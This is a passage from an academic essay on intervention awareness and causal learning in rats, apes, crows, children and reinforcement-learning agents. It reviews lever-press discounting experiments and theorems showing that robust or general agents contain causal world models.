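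Dwyer and Burgess (2011) acknowledge in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour* that they also could not replicate the most important part of the original finding, that making the sound reduced feeder visits only after common-cause training. This favours interference over causal reasoning, because if the lever gets in the way of feeder visits, it should do so whatever the rat has learned.

Dwyer and Burgess acknowledge that interference between two activities does not rule out reasoning. Someone who sees a wet window may normally infer that it is raining and bring in the washing. If they have just turned on a sprinkler at the front of the house, being there keeps them from taking in the washing at the back, but they may also understand that it isn't raining. Dwyer and Burgess still prefer the simpler explanation because of Morgan's Canon, an 1894 rule that one should not credit an animal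 with a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for its behaviour. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has objected to this use of the Canon. Burgess (2012), in *Associative analyses of reasoning-like behaviour in rats*, accepts that logic alone gives no reason to prefer the simpler account, and concludes that more experiments are the best way to decide.

*Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats* (Burgess, Dwyer and Honey, 2012) reports three such experiments. In the first, rats responded less to a sound when it followed a press on a new lever, whether they had learned a common cause or a chain, which again counts against the causal account.

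In the second experiment, the rats first learned that the lever might produce the sound. Afterwards, pressing it no longer reduced their response. This is hard to explain by causal reasoning, because a rat that reasons causally should discount more confidently once it knows what the lever does. It is also hard to explain by interference, at least if rats spend as long on a familiar lever as on a new one. The result fits best with the idea that a new lever is distracting.

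The third experiment replaced the lever with a signal the rats had learned to associate with the sound. After common-cause training, they responded more to the sound when it followed this signal than when it followed a different one. If they had treated the signal as an alternative explanation for the sound, they should have responded less.

It may matter that the rats did not produce the signal themselves. Leising, Wong and colleagues, in *The Special Status of Actions in Causal Reasoning in Rats* (2008), had already found that rats discounted the light when their own action produced the tone but not when another event preceded the tone. They argued that actions are special causes because they are independent of other events and reliably produce their effects. The two laboratories therefore agree that an outside event does not lead rats to discount the light, but disagree about whether this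 is because rats treat their own actions as interventions or because levers affect behaviour in other ways.

### Watching the rats more closely

Bowers and Timberlake repeated the common-cause experiment with 20 rats, but recorded contact with the feeder and the lever every tenth of a second. They also recorded what the rats did before the tone, which Blaisdell and colleagues had not done. They found the original effect again. During the ten-second tone, rats that had triggered the tone spent about 1.3 seconds less at the feeder than their partners, which only heard it.

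In the ten seconds before the press, however, the same rats had spent about 1.2 seconds more at the feeder than their partners. Leising and colleagues had reported no such difference, but they measured and processed their data differently. In the new experiment, feeder visits were already falling several seconds before the rats touched the lever, so the tone cannot have started the decline. Bowers and Timberlake explain that the lever is about the size of a rat's prey and a hungry rat often grabs and bites it as it would a cricket. The tone therefore sounds when the rat has just switched from searching the feeder to biting the lever.

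The listening rats also pressed their levers, though the presses had no effect. Their feeder visits rose before a press, dropped below the usual level around it and then rose again. Rats can therefore show most of this pattern without hearing a tone they caused, let alone reasoning about it.

The same data are evidence against simple interference. Rats that had sounded the tone were at the far end of the chamber at least as much as their partners, so they were not staying by the lever. Over periods of two to six seconds, lever contact and feeder visits had an average correlation of only −0.03. Bowers and Timberlake estimated that interference would need a correlation stronger than −0.8 to explain the whole effect. Dwyer and Burgess had already argued that such correlations are the wrong test, because a more active rat may do more of everything, and that researchers should compare conditions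 instead. Their objection to correlations is fair, but it does not explain why the rats visited the feeder more before they pressed the lever.

Bowers and Timberlake go further and say their findings contradict the causal account too, because rats at a peak of feeding motivation do not look like rats that have stopped expecting food. This seems too strong, since a rat could be in the middle of a feeding sequence and also discount the tone. Their experiment did not include the noise or the chain, so it can't show whether the reduction depends on what the rats have learned. It does show that the basic effect, which most people cite as evidence that rats understand interventions, has another likely cause.

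They also object on logical grounds that, in the causal model, the tone is evidence for food only while the rat does not know whether the light is on. A rat that can see an unlit bulb should not expect food from either kind of tone. Blaisdell and colleagues had removed the bulb before the tests in their second experiment, after a pilot study in which rats with chain training did not respond reliably to the tone with the bulb present. Blaisdell later suggested that rats distinguish between a light that is off and a light they cannot check. If so, the objection is weaker when the bulb is gone. Bowers and Timberlake suggest that some unseen event might cause the light, the tone and the food together, in which case the prediction about the lever still holds.

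### Timing, habits and the brain

An experiment on the order of events provides some support for the causal account. Sawa and Kurihara (2014), in *The effect of temporal information among events on Bayesian causal inference in rats*, reasoned that a cause should come before its effects, so rats that experience the events simultaneously should have no basis for a common-cause model. For one group of rats, a first event came before a second event in some trials and before sugar water in others. Another group experienced the same pairings, but the two members of each pair occurred at the same time. In the test, pressing a lever produced the second event.

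The rats that had experienced events in succession poked less than the others during the first three test presentations (t(21) = 2.61, P < 0.05). Sawa and Kurihara then trained 16 more rats in the same two ways, but presented the second event regardless of what the rats did. These groups poked almost equally, averaging 2.42 times after simultaneous training and 2.71 after successive training. The difference therefore seems to depend on both the order of events in training and the rat's own press, as a causal account would predict.

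The group that poked less also pressed the lever about twice as often, 14.08 times on average against 6.83. Sawa and Kurihara reply that within each group, rats that pressed more did not poke significantly less. Dwyer and Burgess consider this kind of comparison uninformative. The result weakly supports causal reasoning, but interference from the lever could still explain part or all of it.

If rats discount because they understand what their presses do, they should discount more when they press deliberately than when they press out of habit. Wong (2013), in *Neural Investigations into Causal Interventions and Reasoning in Rats*, tested this in Blaisdell's laboratory. Some rats learned to press the lever depending on whether they wanted the outcome, while others learned to press it habitually. Only the deliberate pressers should have discounted. In another experiment, Wong damaged the posterior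 dorsomedial striatum, which rats need to learn which actions lead to which outcomes, and expected this to abolish discounting. The data supported neither prediction. Wong also had to look for conditions under which the basic effect would appear at all, including a quieter sound.

Kutlu and Schmajuk have shown that a purely associative model can also reproduce the rats' behaviour. Bowers and Timberlake attribute this to the model's assumption that the rat learns a negative link between pressing the lever and getting food, which is plausible because no food arrives during the test. A rat's behaviour after its first press is therefore especially informative, since the rat has not yet had a chance to learn that pressing brings no food.

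The experiments establish that rats visit the feeder less after a tone they have made, at least under some conditions, but not that they do so because they represent the press as an intervention. The strongest evidence for that explanation would be a reduction that reliably appears after common-cause training but not after other training. Blaisdell and colleagues found this pattern, but Dwyer, Burgess and Honey failed to find it in two attempts.

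### Learning from wind, from others and from oneself

The other sign is that an agent invents an intervention, which a rat pressing a lever in these experiments does not have to do. In 1997, the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call imagined an ape that sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall from it. They doubted that the ape would then shake a branch itself. Torresan and Baltieri report that most researchers still regard this kind of learning as exclusively human.

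Torresan and Baltieri, following Woodward, distinguish three sources of causal knowledge. An agent can learn from its own actions, as when an ape shakes a branch and gets fruit. It can learn from other agents, as when the ape watches another ape shake the branch. It can also learn from natural events, such as the wind shaking the branch.

An agent that learns from its own actions has already made the movement that worked, and an ape watching another ape can imitate its movements. An ape watching the wind shake a branch has no body to imitate, so it must work out for itself that some movement it can make would shake the branch too. To do this, it must represent the shaking separately from whatever produced it, because the wind and an arm have little in common except that both can shake the branch.

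The observer also has to pick the right cause. Völter and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes and children infer causal relations*, consider a version of the scene in which monkeys are moving about in the tree when the wind blows and the fruit falls. A chimpanzee could associate the falling fruit with both, but it can't tell from one observation whether the wind alone brought the fruit down or whether monkeys can do so as well. If the monkeys move about on a calm day and no fruit falls, they are less likely to be a cause. Torresan and Baltieri report that chimpanzees can use such patterns to infer causes in simple experiments. But choosing the right cause from a pattern is easier than finding a new way to produce that cause.

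Learning from other agents does not always require causal knowledge. Researchers distinguish imitation (copying movements) from emulation (reproducing results). In one experiment that Torresan and Baltieri describe, chimpanzees watched a person use a tool to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The chimpanzees copied every action, including useless ones, when the box was opaque, but left out the useless ones when it was transparent. An ape that emulates has at least identified the result that matters, although it has also seen that an arm can produce it.

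"Ghost" conditions are closer to the example of wind moving a tree. Experimenters pull invisible strings so that an apparatus seems to operate by itself, then test whether an animal that has watched can operate it. Some primates have benefited from watching. But a laboratory box usually has a door or handle that suggests the right movement, so the animal has less to invent than it would with a tree.

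### Peanuts and stones in water

In the floating-peanut task, a peanut floats in a vertical tube, too far down for an ape to reach. The ape can raise it by adding water. Mendes, Hanus and Call gave the task to five orangutans in *Raising the Level* (2007). All five collected water from a drinker, spat it into the tube and got the peanut on their first trial, using about three mouthfuls on average.

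To Torresan and Baltieri, this behaviour looks like a capacity to intervene. The ape has no reason to value water in a tube for its own sake. It changes the water level to move the peanut, much as an animal uses a stick to shake fruit from a branch.

But the ape could do this without planning it all in advance. It might first spit into the tube for some other reason, such as frustration, then spit twice more because seeing the peanut rise a little each time is rewarding. Hiding the rising peanut from view could test this explanation. Torresan and Baltieri report that some primates have succeeded without such visual feedback, which would be hard to explain by gradual reward. They also note that the evidence on whether animals solve such problems in their heads is contradictory.

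The peanut task doesn't test learning by watching either. Nobody showed the orangutans that water lifts peanuts, and they may have learned something similar from years of handling water and food. The task shows that an animal can put old knowledge to a new use, but not whether it can reproduce an effect it has seen, which is what the wind-shaken branch tests.

Crows have faced a related problem, in which they drop stones into a tube of water to raise floating food. Torresan and Baltieri describe several experiments in which the crows chose objects that worked well, for example preferring large, solid objects to hollow ones. This suggests that the birds attend to properties that affect the water level.

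A variation of the task gave a different result. Three tubes stood in a row, with food in the middle one, which was too narrow for stones. A hidden U-shaped pipe underneath connected it to one of its neighbours, so stones dropped into that neighbour raised the food, while stones dropped into the other did not. All the crows chose between the outer tubes at random.

The crows may have understood displacement and still failed because they expected a stone to affect only the tube it falls into, which is normally true. A person who had never seen connected pipes might also be puzzled. The result is a problem for the view that they learn only from seeing the food rise, since the correct tube provided exactly that feedback. The failure shows that the birds did not infer a hidden link from its effects, as an agent with a flexible causal model might have done after enough trials.

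Other experiments suggest that crows can take account of things they cannot see. In one that Torresan and Baltieri describe, a food dispenser worked only if a bird put a heavy enough object on it. Crows watched objects move in a breeze and then chose ones of the right weight. They learned about the objects from a natural event, much as the ape would have to learn from the wind. But the crows were already familiar with putting objects on the dispenser and learned from the breeze only which object to use, whereas the ape under the tree needs a new action.

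### Crows and two-year-olds

In the most direct comparison, *Of Babies and Birds* (2014), Taylor and colleagues tested whether an observer can see that one event goes with another and then produce a new action to bring about the same result. Children aged 24 months could do this, but New Caledonian crows, which make their own tools in the wild, could not. Taylor and colleagues concluded that complex tool use is not enough for this ability to evolve, and that the ability can be separate from other kinds of causal understanding.

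Skilled tool use is weak evidence of intervention awareness. A crow that pokes a grub out of a log with a twig changes one thing to affect another, and it may understand a good deal about twigs, but it could have learned all of that from its own actions. Failure on a laboratory task is also hard to interpret. A crow might represent the cause correctly but not think of the right movement, or it might be less interested than a child in a box on a table.

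Goddu and Gopnik (2024), in *The Development of Human Causal Learning and Reasoning*, also distinguish acting from intervening, and write that fewer animals learn to intervene. They argue that human causal understanding differs from that of other animals in being depersonalised and decontextualised. People treat a cause as the same whoever or whatever sets it off, and they can apply their understanding of it far from where they learned it. A child who sees the wind shake a branch needs depersonalised understanding to treat the wind's shaking and their own as the same thing.

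Young children have this ability only in some circumstances. In *Just Do It?* (2010), Bonawitz, Woodward and colleagues showed children one event that reliably came before another. Two-year-olds learned to predict the second event from the first, but unlike children of almost four, they did not spontaneously produce the first event to see whether the second would follow. The two-year-olds succeeded if an agent had started the events, if the objects touched each other, or if the experimenter used causal language.

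This helps explain how two-year-olds can pass one test of learning by watching and fail another. It is also an unusually clear case of prediction without intervention. The toddlers had learned the correlation and were physically able to produce the first event, but they apparently did not connect the correlation with their own ability to act until something marked the events as cause and effect. A causal model with the right variables may still be useless for intervening if the agent doesn't recognize that it can set one of them.

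### The upside-down trap

Success can be as hard to interpret as failure. In the trap-tube task, an animal uses a stick to push food out of a transparent tube that has a hole in its floor. If the food passes over the hole, it falls into a trap and the animal loses it. Most capuchin monkeys struggled with the task, and the few that solved it did so after much trial and error.

Such a monkey might understand that food falls through holes. It might also have learned a simple rule, such as "push the food away from the trap." To tell these apart, experimenters turned the tube upside down, so that the hole was at the top and could no longer catch anything. Let C be 1 if the monkey pushes the food past the trap and 0 if it pushes it the other way. Let W be 1 if the trap works and 0 if it is upside down. The monkey gets the food, F, according to

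F = 1 − C × W

With the trap in its usual position, F = 1 − C, so the monkey gets food only if it chooses C = 0, pushing the food away from the trap. A monkey that always pushes away from the trap as a rule and one that understands what the hole does will both get food every time. With the trap upside down, F = 1 whatever the monkey does. The monkey following the rule will still push the food away from the trap, while the one that understands the hole has no reason to prefer either end.

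Torresan and Baltieri conclude that most of the monkeys they discuss relied on an association along the lines of "insert the stick, out comes the reward". That may be right, but the upside-down trap is a weaker test than it seems. Avoiding a harmless trap takes no extra effort, so an animal that fully understood the hole could still avoid it out of habit, just as people walk around closed manhole covers. A better test would make the habit require more effort. For example, experimenters could place the stick at the end from which the monkey must push the food past the harmless trap, so that avoiding the trap means a long detour.

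Some chimpanzees did better than the monkeys, choosing the correct end almost immediately when the layout changed. A rule based only on the distance between the food and the ends of the tube would not explain this. It suggests that the chimpanzees planned around the trap, although researchers disagree about that too. Changing the layout, like clamping the branch for the two robots discussed earlier, separates agents that have behaved alike until then. Researchers have since given similar puzzles to machines.

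### From behaviour to inner representation

A rat that discounted reliably, on its first press and only after common-cause training, would have to distinguish tones it made from other tones and use the difference when predicting food. That ability is part of intervention awareness, but it would leave open how the rat represents the press. The rat might treat the press as setting the tone from outside, which removes the causal arrow from the light to the tone. Or it might treat the press as one more possible cause of the tone, as someone who has just rung their own doorbell doesn't expect a visitor. In another paper, Bowers and Timberlake (2018) observe that Blaisdell and colleagues' analysis treated the lever press no differently from other hypothetical causes. When the press always produces the tone, both representations lead to the same prediction.

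Discounting also isn't evidence of purpose. The rats may have pressed the lever by accident or because it was something to bite, and the tone didn't benefit them. Torresan and Baltieri acknowledge that the findings don't prove that rats can intervene to set off a causal path, such as the one from the light to the food. Discounting concerns what an agent infers after an intervention, but the earlier definition also requires that the agent intend the change as a means to something else.

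Inventing a new intervention after watching has almost the opposite strengths as evidence. An ape that saw the wind shake fruit from a branch and then shook the branch itself would very probably represent the shaking as separate from its own movements, and would be shaking the branch to get the fruit. But it could do so without understanding the difference between seeing and doing. An agent that notices that the barometer falls before it rains might turn the needle down because it wants rain. Like the ape, it would have watched a natural pattern and found a new movement to change one thing in the hope of affecting another, but intervention awareness should have stopped it from expecting the needle to affect the rain.

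An agent that had only watched the light, the tone and the food could show both abilities at once if it were given two new levers, one that turns on the light and one that sounds the tone. When it wants food, it should press only the light lever. If it presses the tone lever by mistake, it should not go to the feeder when the tone sounds. A fused representation, which joins an action to its outcome in a single unit, would not help on the first try, because the agent would never have performed either action before.

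## Whether reinforcement learning already gives agents this awareness

An ordinary reinforcement-learning program that had only watched the light, the tone and the food would have nothing stored about either of the two new levers, so it would have to try them both. Torresan and Baltieri don't set out a formal argument for their view that such programs lack intervention awareness, but their definitions suggest one:

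1. To be aware of intervening, an agent must represent something in its environment, such as a branch, separately from the movement that affects it.
2. Engineers build reinforcement-learning agents from policies, value functions and one-step prediction models, which link only movements and outcomes.
3. Therefore, these agents act without representing any of their actions as interventions.

The requirement about the branch follows from the definition of intervening. The claim about policies, value functions and prediction models is empirical, and the argument could fail there.

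A policy only gives an action for each situation. A Q-value is a single number for a situation and an action, much like the fused representation that links a swing of the stick directly to the fruit. A one-step prediction model looks more promising because the next state may include a shaking branch, but the model may not represent the branch separately. Schulte and Poupart (2024) point out in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that reinforcement-learning theory usually treats a state as a single unit, while a causal model describes it with a list of variables. Suppose states differ only in whether the animal holds a stick, whether the branch is shaking and whether the fruit is down, which gives eight possible states. A model that simply numbers them might record that swinging in state 5 leads to state 8 nine times out of ten. It could predict very well without showing that states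 4 and 8 both have a shaking branch.

If the state is a list of variables, the claim is too strong even for value functions. An agent can then assign a high value to "branch shaking, fruit still up" whether the wind or its own arm shook the branch, which separates the branch from the movement. But the value function still doesn't distinguish seeing from doing. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 when it rains and can see only a barometer's needle. After many low readings followed by rain, it has V(low) = 1. Standard learning methods estimate an action's value partly from the value of the state it leads to. So the first time the agent turns the needle down by hand, its estimate for that action rises towards 1, although turning the needle doesn't affect the weather. The estimate falls again only after some dry days.

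### Learning from one's own actions

Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent that learns online, by acting and observing the results, learns causal effects even if nobody gives it a causal model. Causes come before their effects, so a reward cannot have caused the action that preceded it. The correlation between an action and a later reward could mislead the agent only if some hidden factor influenced both. But the agent chose the action based on its own observations and beliefs, so nothing that influenced the choice is hidden from it.

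They call a set of observed variables O "action sufficient" if it includes every direct cause of the action. For any such set and any later outcome Y,

P(Y | O, A = a) = P(Y | O, do(A = a))

The reason is similar to why q cancelled in the prize-or-frog problem. An intervention deletes the factor for the action, P(a | its causes), while ordinary conditioning keeps it. But once the observations have fixed all the causes of the action, this factor is the same in every remaining case, so it cancels. Schulte and Poupart prove that the equality also holds for predicted rewards, predicted next states and Q-values. The equality requires the agent to take the action at least occasionally in the given situation, because otherwise there is no conditional probability to learn.

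Learning from other people's data can go wrong, as their ice hockey example shows. A player is near the goal half the time and healthy half the time, and the goalkeeper is healthy half the time, all independently. The player shoots only when near the goal and healthy. A shot scores if the player is near the goal and healthy and the goalkeeper is unhealthy. Players who know they are healthy and near the goal can learn from experience that their shots score half the time, which is also the true effect of shooting.

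Now imagine a coach who learns from recordings that don't show the player's health. The coach also finds that shots from near the goal score half the time, because only healthy players shoot. But if the coach orders a player near the goal to shoot, that player has only an even chance of being healthy:

P(score | near, do(shot)) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The coach might also ask whether a player who held back near the goal would have scored by shooting. The player wouldn't have, because holding back shows that the player wasn't healthy.

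The mistake also distorts the value of whole strategies. Suppose a team that doesn't shoot keeps its position near the goal half the time, and the coach considers having players there shoot at random half the time. If V is the chance of eventually scoring, the coach's two ways of calculating it are:

With observed scoring rates: V = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × V, so V = 1/3

With causal effects: V = 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 × V, so V = 1/6

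The recordings therefore make the strategy look twice as good as it is.

An agent can safely learn from recordings if they show everything that influenced the recorded choices. The Go program AlphaGo, for instance, first learned from games between human masters, and it had all the information about the board that they had. A self-driving car can't safely learn from drone footage that doesn't show the brake lights the human drivers were reacting to.

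Schulte and Poupart assume that an agent is "transparent to itself". This is reasonable for most programs, but it isn't true of every learner. The gamblers in the casino example learned from their own plays but didn't notice that being drunk affected their choices. A program could have the same problem if one component chose actions using information that the learning component never received.

Even an agent that learns online can't answer every causal question from conditional probabilities. Suppose a player passes, the team fails to score, and the player wonders whether a shot would have gone in. The failure may be evidence about the goalkeeper. Schulte and Poupart show that hindsight questions like this one require a causal model.

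### Effects of movements and effects of interventions

Schulte and Poupart show that reinforcement-learning agents learn more than correlations when they learn online, but the complaint against reinforcement learning is a different one. Bareinboim and colleagues also describe working out the effects of actions as typical of reinforcement learning.

However, the A in do(A = a) is the agent's own output. Schulte and Poupart note that the do operation can apply to any variable in the hockey model, for example to ask what would happen if somebody injured a player, but they apply it only to the agent's action because their argument needs nothing more. An embodied agent that learns online therefore learns what follows from a torque or a step. It learns the effects of climbing a tree in the same way as the effects of swinging a stick. Torresan and Baltieri count understanding what one's movements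 lead to as acting, so this knowledge doesn't meet their definition of intervening.

Tiring out the goalkeeper in order to score would be an intervention, but a hockey-playing program could learn to do this without representing the intervention. If skating in circles happened to tire the goalkeeper, and goals followed, the Q-value of skating in circles would rise. The program would then behave as if it planned to tire the goalkeeper, although it might have learned only that skating in circles leads to goals.

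A related proposal concerns the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Torresan and Baltieri cite recent work that interprets the advantage as the causal effect of an action on the return (the total discounted reward) and estimates it directly from experience. They suggest that building intervention-aware agents might begin with reinterpreting existing tools in this way.

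Swinging the stick is worth 9 to the animal, climbing 7 and resting 0. If its policy picks each option a third of the time, then V = 16/3, or about 5.3. The advantage of swinging is about 3.7, that of climbing 1.7 and that of resting −5.3. These are causal effects in the sense that each compares setting the action with leaving the choice to the policy. But swinging and climbing both have positive advantages, and the figure of 3.7 doesn't show that swinging works through a branch. The advantage also depends on the animal's policy. If the animal always swings, V is 9 and the advantage of swinging is 0, although the stick still brings down the fruit. An agent that knows only its advantages can choose well between movements, but it can't work out what to do when someone clamps the branch.

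### What a robust agent must have learned

A more serious challenge to the argument is that training may produce causal models that no engineer designed. If so, we can learn little about what an agent represents by listing the parts engineers used to build it.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent that copes with enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. The agent in their theorem observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. Its regret is the difference between the best possible expected utility and what it achieves. The main assumptions are:

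- The decision does not affect anything in the environment that in turn affects the utility.
- No single policy is best for every possible state of the environment, so the agent has something to adapt to.
- The agent has a low-regret policy for every change in a large class, and knows which change has happened. The class contains "local" interventions, which fix a variable or transform its value without regard to the other variables, and random mixtures of them.

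If the agent is optimal after every such change, its policies determine the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence its utility, including those it can't observe. The only exceptions are environments too finely tuned to arise by chance. If the agent has a small regret, its policies determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to the regret, and the weakest arrows may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to adapt to all these changes.

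The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent bets on whether a fruit will fall, and wins 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A researcher who knows these payoffs wants to find p, the probability that the fruit falls when someone shakes the branch. The researcher announces that someone will definitely shake the branch, but that with probability 1 − q they will first glue the fruit in place. The fruit then falls with probability q × p. An optimal agent bets on the fall when q × p is more than one half, and against it when q × p is less. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, the researcher can conclude that

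p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8

The researcher can do the same for a branch that someone holds still, mixing in cases where someone knocks the fruit off directly. If the fruit falls from a still branch with probability 0.1, then shaking the branch must affect the fruit, since 0.1 differs from 0.8. Repeating this for each variable reveals the graph. Richens and Everitt demonstrated the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables.

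The agent is like a doctor who moves to a new ward where all the patients have received some treatment. A doctor who can immediately make good decisions there, without experimenting on patients, must know how the treatment affects various diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

However, the agent in this theorem never intervenes. It only places bets, while somebody else shakes the branch and glues the fruit. It could know everything about branches and fruit without having an arm, or without connecting that knowledge to its arm, like the two-year-olds who could predict the second of two events but did not try to produce it by starting the first. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that their first assumption excludes most control and reinforcement-learning tasks, in which actions affect the reward by changing the environment. They expect the result to extend to such tasks because the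 assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title states this extension, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

### What a general agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that do change their environment. Each agent receives a goal such as "reach state s" or "take action a in state s, then return". Goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives joined by "or". The environment has a finite number of states, and its dynamics don't change over time. The agent can see every state and get from any state to any other. It follows a fixed rule that gives one action for each history and goal. For every goal with up to n steps, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

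From this agent's choices alone, a researcher can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.23 when n = 10, 0.07 when n = 100 and 0.02 when n = 1,000. For any δ below 1, the error approaches zero as n grows. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have learned an accurate model if its success rate on very long goals stays within a fixed factor of the best possible.

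This proof also looks for a point at which the agent switches. Suppose fruit in an orchard grows back, and a swing of a stick brings down a fruit with probability P = 0.7. The researcher gives the agent the goal of making ten swings with either at most r successes or more than r successes. An optimal agent pursues whichever alternative is more likely, and its choice of action shows which one it is pursuing. For r = 6, it aims for more than six successes (probability 0.65). For r = 7, it aims for at most seven (probability 0.62). From this switch, the researcher can infer that P is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 swings, the agent switches at r = 70, which puts P between about 0.694 and 0.704.

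Richens and colleagues prove, however, that even a perfect agent need not reveal anything about the probabilities if it optimizes only for the next step. An agent whose only goal is to get food right now has to pick the button most likely to give it, but doesn't have to estimate how likely that is.

They also tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents could handle.

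Richens and colleagues show that a general agent may not need to know how branches affect fruit. Suppose that by the next time step after a swing, the branch is shaking and the fruit is on the ground. The agent needs to know how likely each combination of branch and fruit states is, but the same probabilities are almost always compatible with either causal direction. It could achieve every goal in the orchard without knowing whether the shaking brought down the fruit or the falling fruit shook the branch. The difference would matter if someone clamped the branch, which is the kind of change that Richens and Everitt consider. Adapting to new environments therefore requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

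How often the agent observes the world also matters. If it sees the branch shaking before the fruit falls, its model must include how the chance of a fall depends on whether the branch is shaking. The theorem assumes the agent sees everything relevant, so no hidden common cause can explain this dependence, which therefore reflects the branch's effect on the fruit. Richens and colleagues leave open how much causal knowledge general agents need.

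### Networks trained on causal puzzles

These theorems don't show that ordinary training will produce such agents. Richens and Everitt point out that simple rewards may give an agent a reason to learn a causal model, but that it can't learn one if its training data contain too little information to identify it.

The best-known early evidence that training can give agents intervention awareness comes from Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*. They used a model-free method to train a network with a memory on thousands of small causal systems. Each system had five variables, one of which was always hidden, and each arrow between variables had a strength of −1 or 1. Of the 59,049 possible systems, the researchers reserved 408 for testing, none equivalent to any system used in training.

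In the version with interventions, the network had four steps to gather information. At each step it chose a visible variable, which the environment set to 5, and observed the others. In a final quiz, the environment set a random visible variable to −5 and told the network which one. The network then picked a variable and received its value as a reward. Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, and avoiding the variable that was set earns 0. To do better, the network has to work out how setting that variable affects the others.

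One of the possible systems shows why it matters to distinguish seeing from setting. Let A be the hidden variable, and let the others follow these rules, each with a little noise:

B = −A

C = −A − B

D = A

E = A + D

| Variable | Expected value if B happens to be −5 | Expected value if the environment sets B to −5 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2.5 | 5 |
| D | 2.5 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 0 |

A value of −5 for B would normally be evidence that A was high, and therefore that D and E were high too, but it is not evidence about A if the environment has set B. A network that treated the setting as an observation would pick E and earn 0 on average, while one that treated it as an intervention would pick C and earn 5.

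Dasgupta and colleagues report that their trained networks chose informative interventions, made causal inferences from observations and answered counterfactual questions. In one example, the best purely associative strategy wrongly used the value of a variable that had been set to infer its causes, but a trained network did not. The researchers had fixed the network's weights before testing, so it had to work out each new system from its observations over the preceding few steps.

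This is a counterexample to the idea that model-free training can produce only links between movements and outcomes. But the network had no body. Its designers had already connected each output to a change in exactly one variable, so, unlike an animal in a tree, it never had to discover which movements would set which variables.

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes a similar result from 2016, in which a system trained by a model-free method began to behave in a model-based way. It concludes that a network can develop these abilities if they help with the problems it meets in training. Dasgupta and colleagues met this condition by changing the causal system in every episode, which made memorising the effect of each action useless. An agent that always trains with the same tree and the same stick has no comparable reason to learn about branches.

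A learner may not even have to intervene during training. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found that systems trained only on existing data, but able to interact with their surroundings when tested, could learn strategies for discovering and using causal structure, particularly if the data included explanations. This is consistent with Schulte and Poupart's warning about recordings. A coach can't learn the effect of a shot from recordings that omit the players' health, but recordings of players who take a few practice shots before deciding how to play could teach the strategy of practising first. A learner that later follows this strategy gets its causal knowledge from its own actions.

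The paper doesn't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning. It predicts that language models fine-tuned through interaction will generally develop more robust causal strategies. It also leaves open whether the approach would work in practice without the simplifying assumptions of its experiments.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 result beyond environments that the agent sees completely. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) presents further theorems about what agents need to make robust decisions under uncertainty. These results strengthen the case that capable agents carry information about how their environments work, but they do not by themselves show what the agents do with it. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), "world model" has become an ambiguous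 term that can mean anything from a video generator to a learned simulator, and in some uses of the term even a policy implicitly contains one.

### A model in the policy and a model in use

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. The theorem applies to any policy that performs well enough, whatever its internal design. A table that listed the right action for every history and goal would qualify, and a researcher could calculate the orchard's probabilities from it. Someone could likewise work out the length of the lunar day from a tide table, but the table doesn't use this figure to predict the tides.

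The method of Richens and Everitt also depends on the researcher's concepts. The researcher supplies the list of variables and the utility function, invents mixtures of changes such as "shake the branch, and perhaps glue the fruit", and calculates a model from the agent's answers. The agent must respond correctly to descriptions of these changes, but it need not store "branch" as a separate item. This is a more demanding version of the observer's causal description of a robot. It is better evidence than a description that merely fits the agent's behavior, because no table of practical size could cover such a range of changes. Still, the theorem establishes only that the policy as a whole contains the causal information.

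Richens and colleagues consider using the same method to recover the agent's own model of the world, even if that model is wrong. This works if one assumes that the agent has a model and pursues its goals nearly as well as possible by that model's standards. But a sceptic about intervention awareness doubts, among other things, that the agent has and follows a model.

Looking inside a network provides more direct evidence. Richens and Everitt describe work by Li and colleagues on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had developed an internal representation of the board position. When the researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered position, even when that position was unlike any in its training data. The network was clearly using its representation to make predictions, and extracting a model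 from a policy can never show that kind of use.

Even so, the network used a representation of the board's state, not of its own moves as interventions. The equivalent experiment for the rat's box would find an agent's internal code for "tone sounding" and change it, to see whether the agent went to the food tray. That would show only that the agent uses the tone. To show that it treats its own press as an intervention, researchers would also have to find what distinguishes a tone it made from one it heard, and check that switching this changes its expectation of food in the right direction.

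Richens and colleagues warn of a circularity in experiments like the one on Othello. If researchers say that a network has a world model only when its behaviour adapts correctly to changes in that model, they are assuming the kind of robustness that requires a causal model by the earlier theorem. This matters less here because the question is whether the agent uses such a model, and adapting correctly to internal changes is reasonable evidence that it does.

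### Which agents only act

The requirement that an agent represent part of its environment separately from its own movements survives all these replies. The claim that reinforcement-learning agents link only movements and outcomes survives for some agents but not for others:

| Agent | What it must have learned | Does it only act? |
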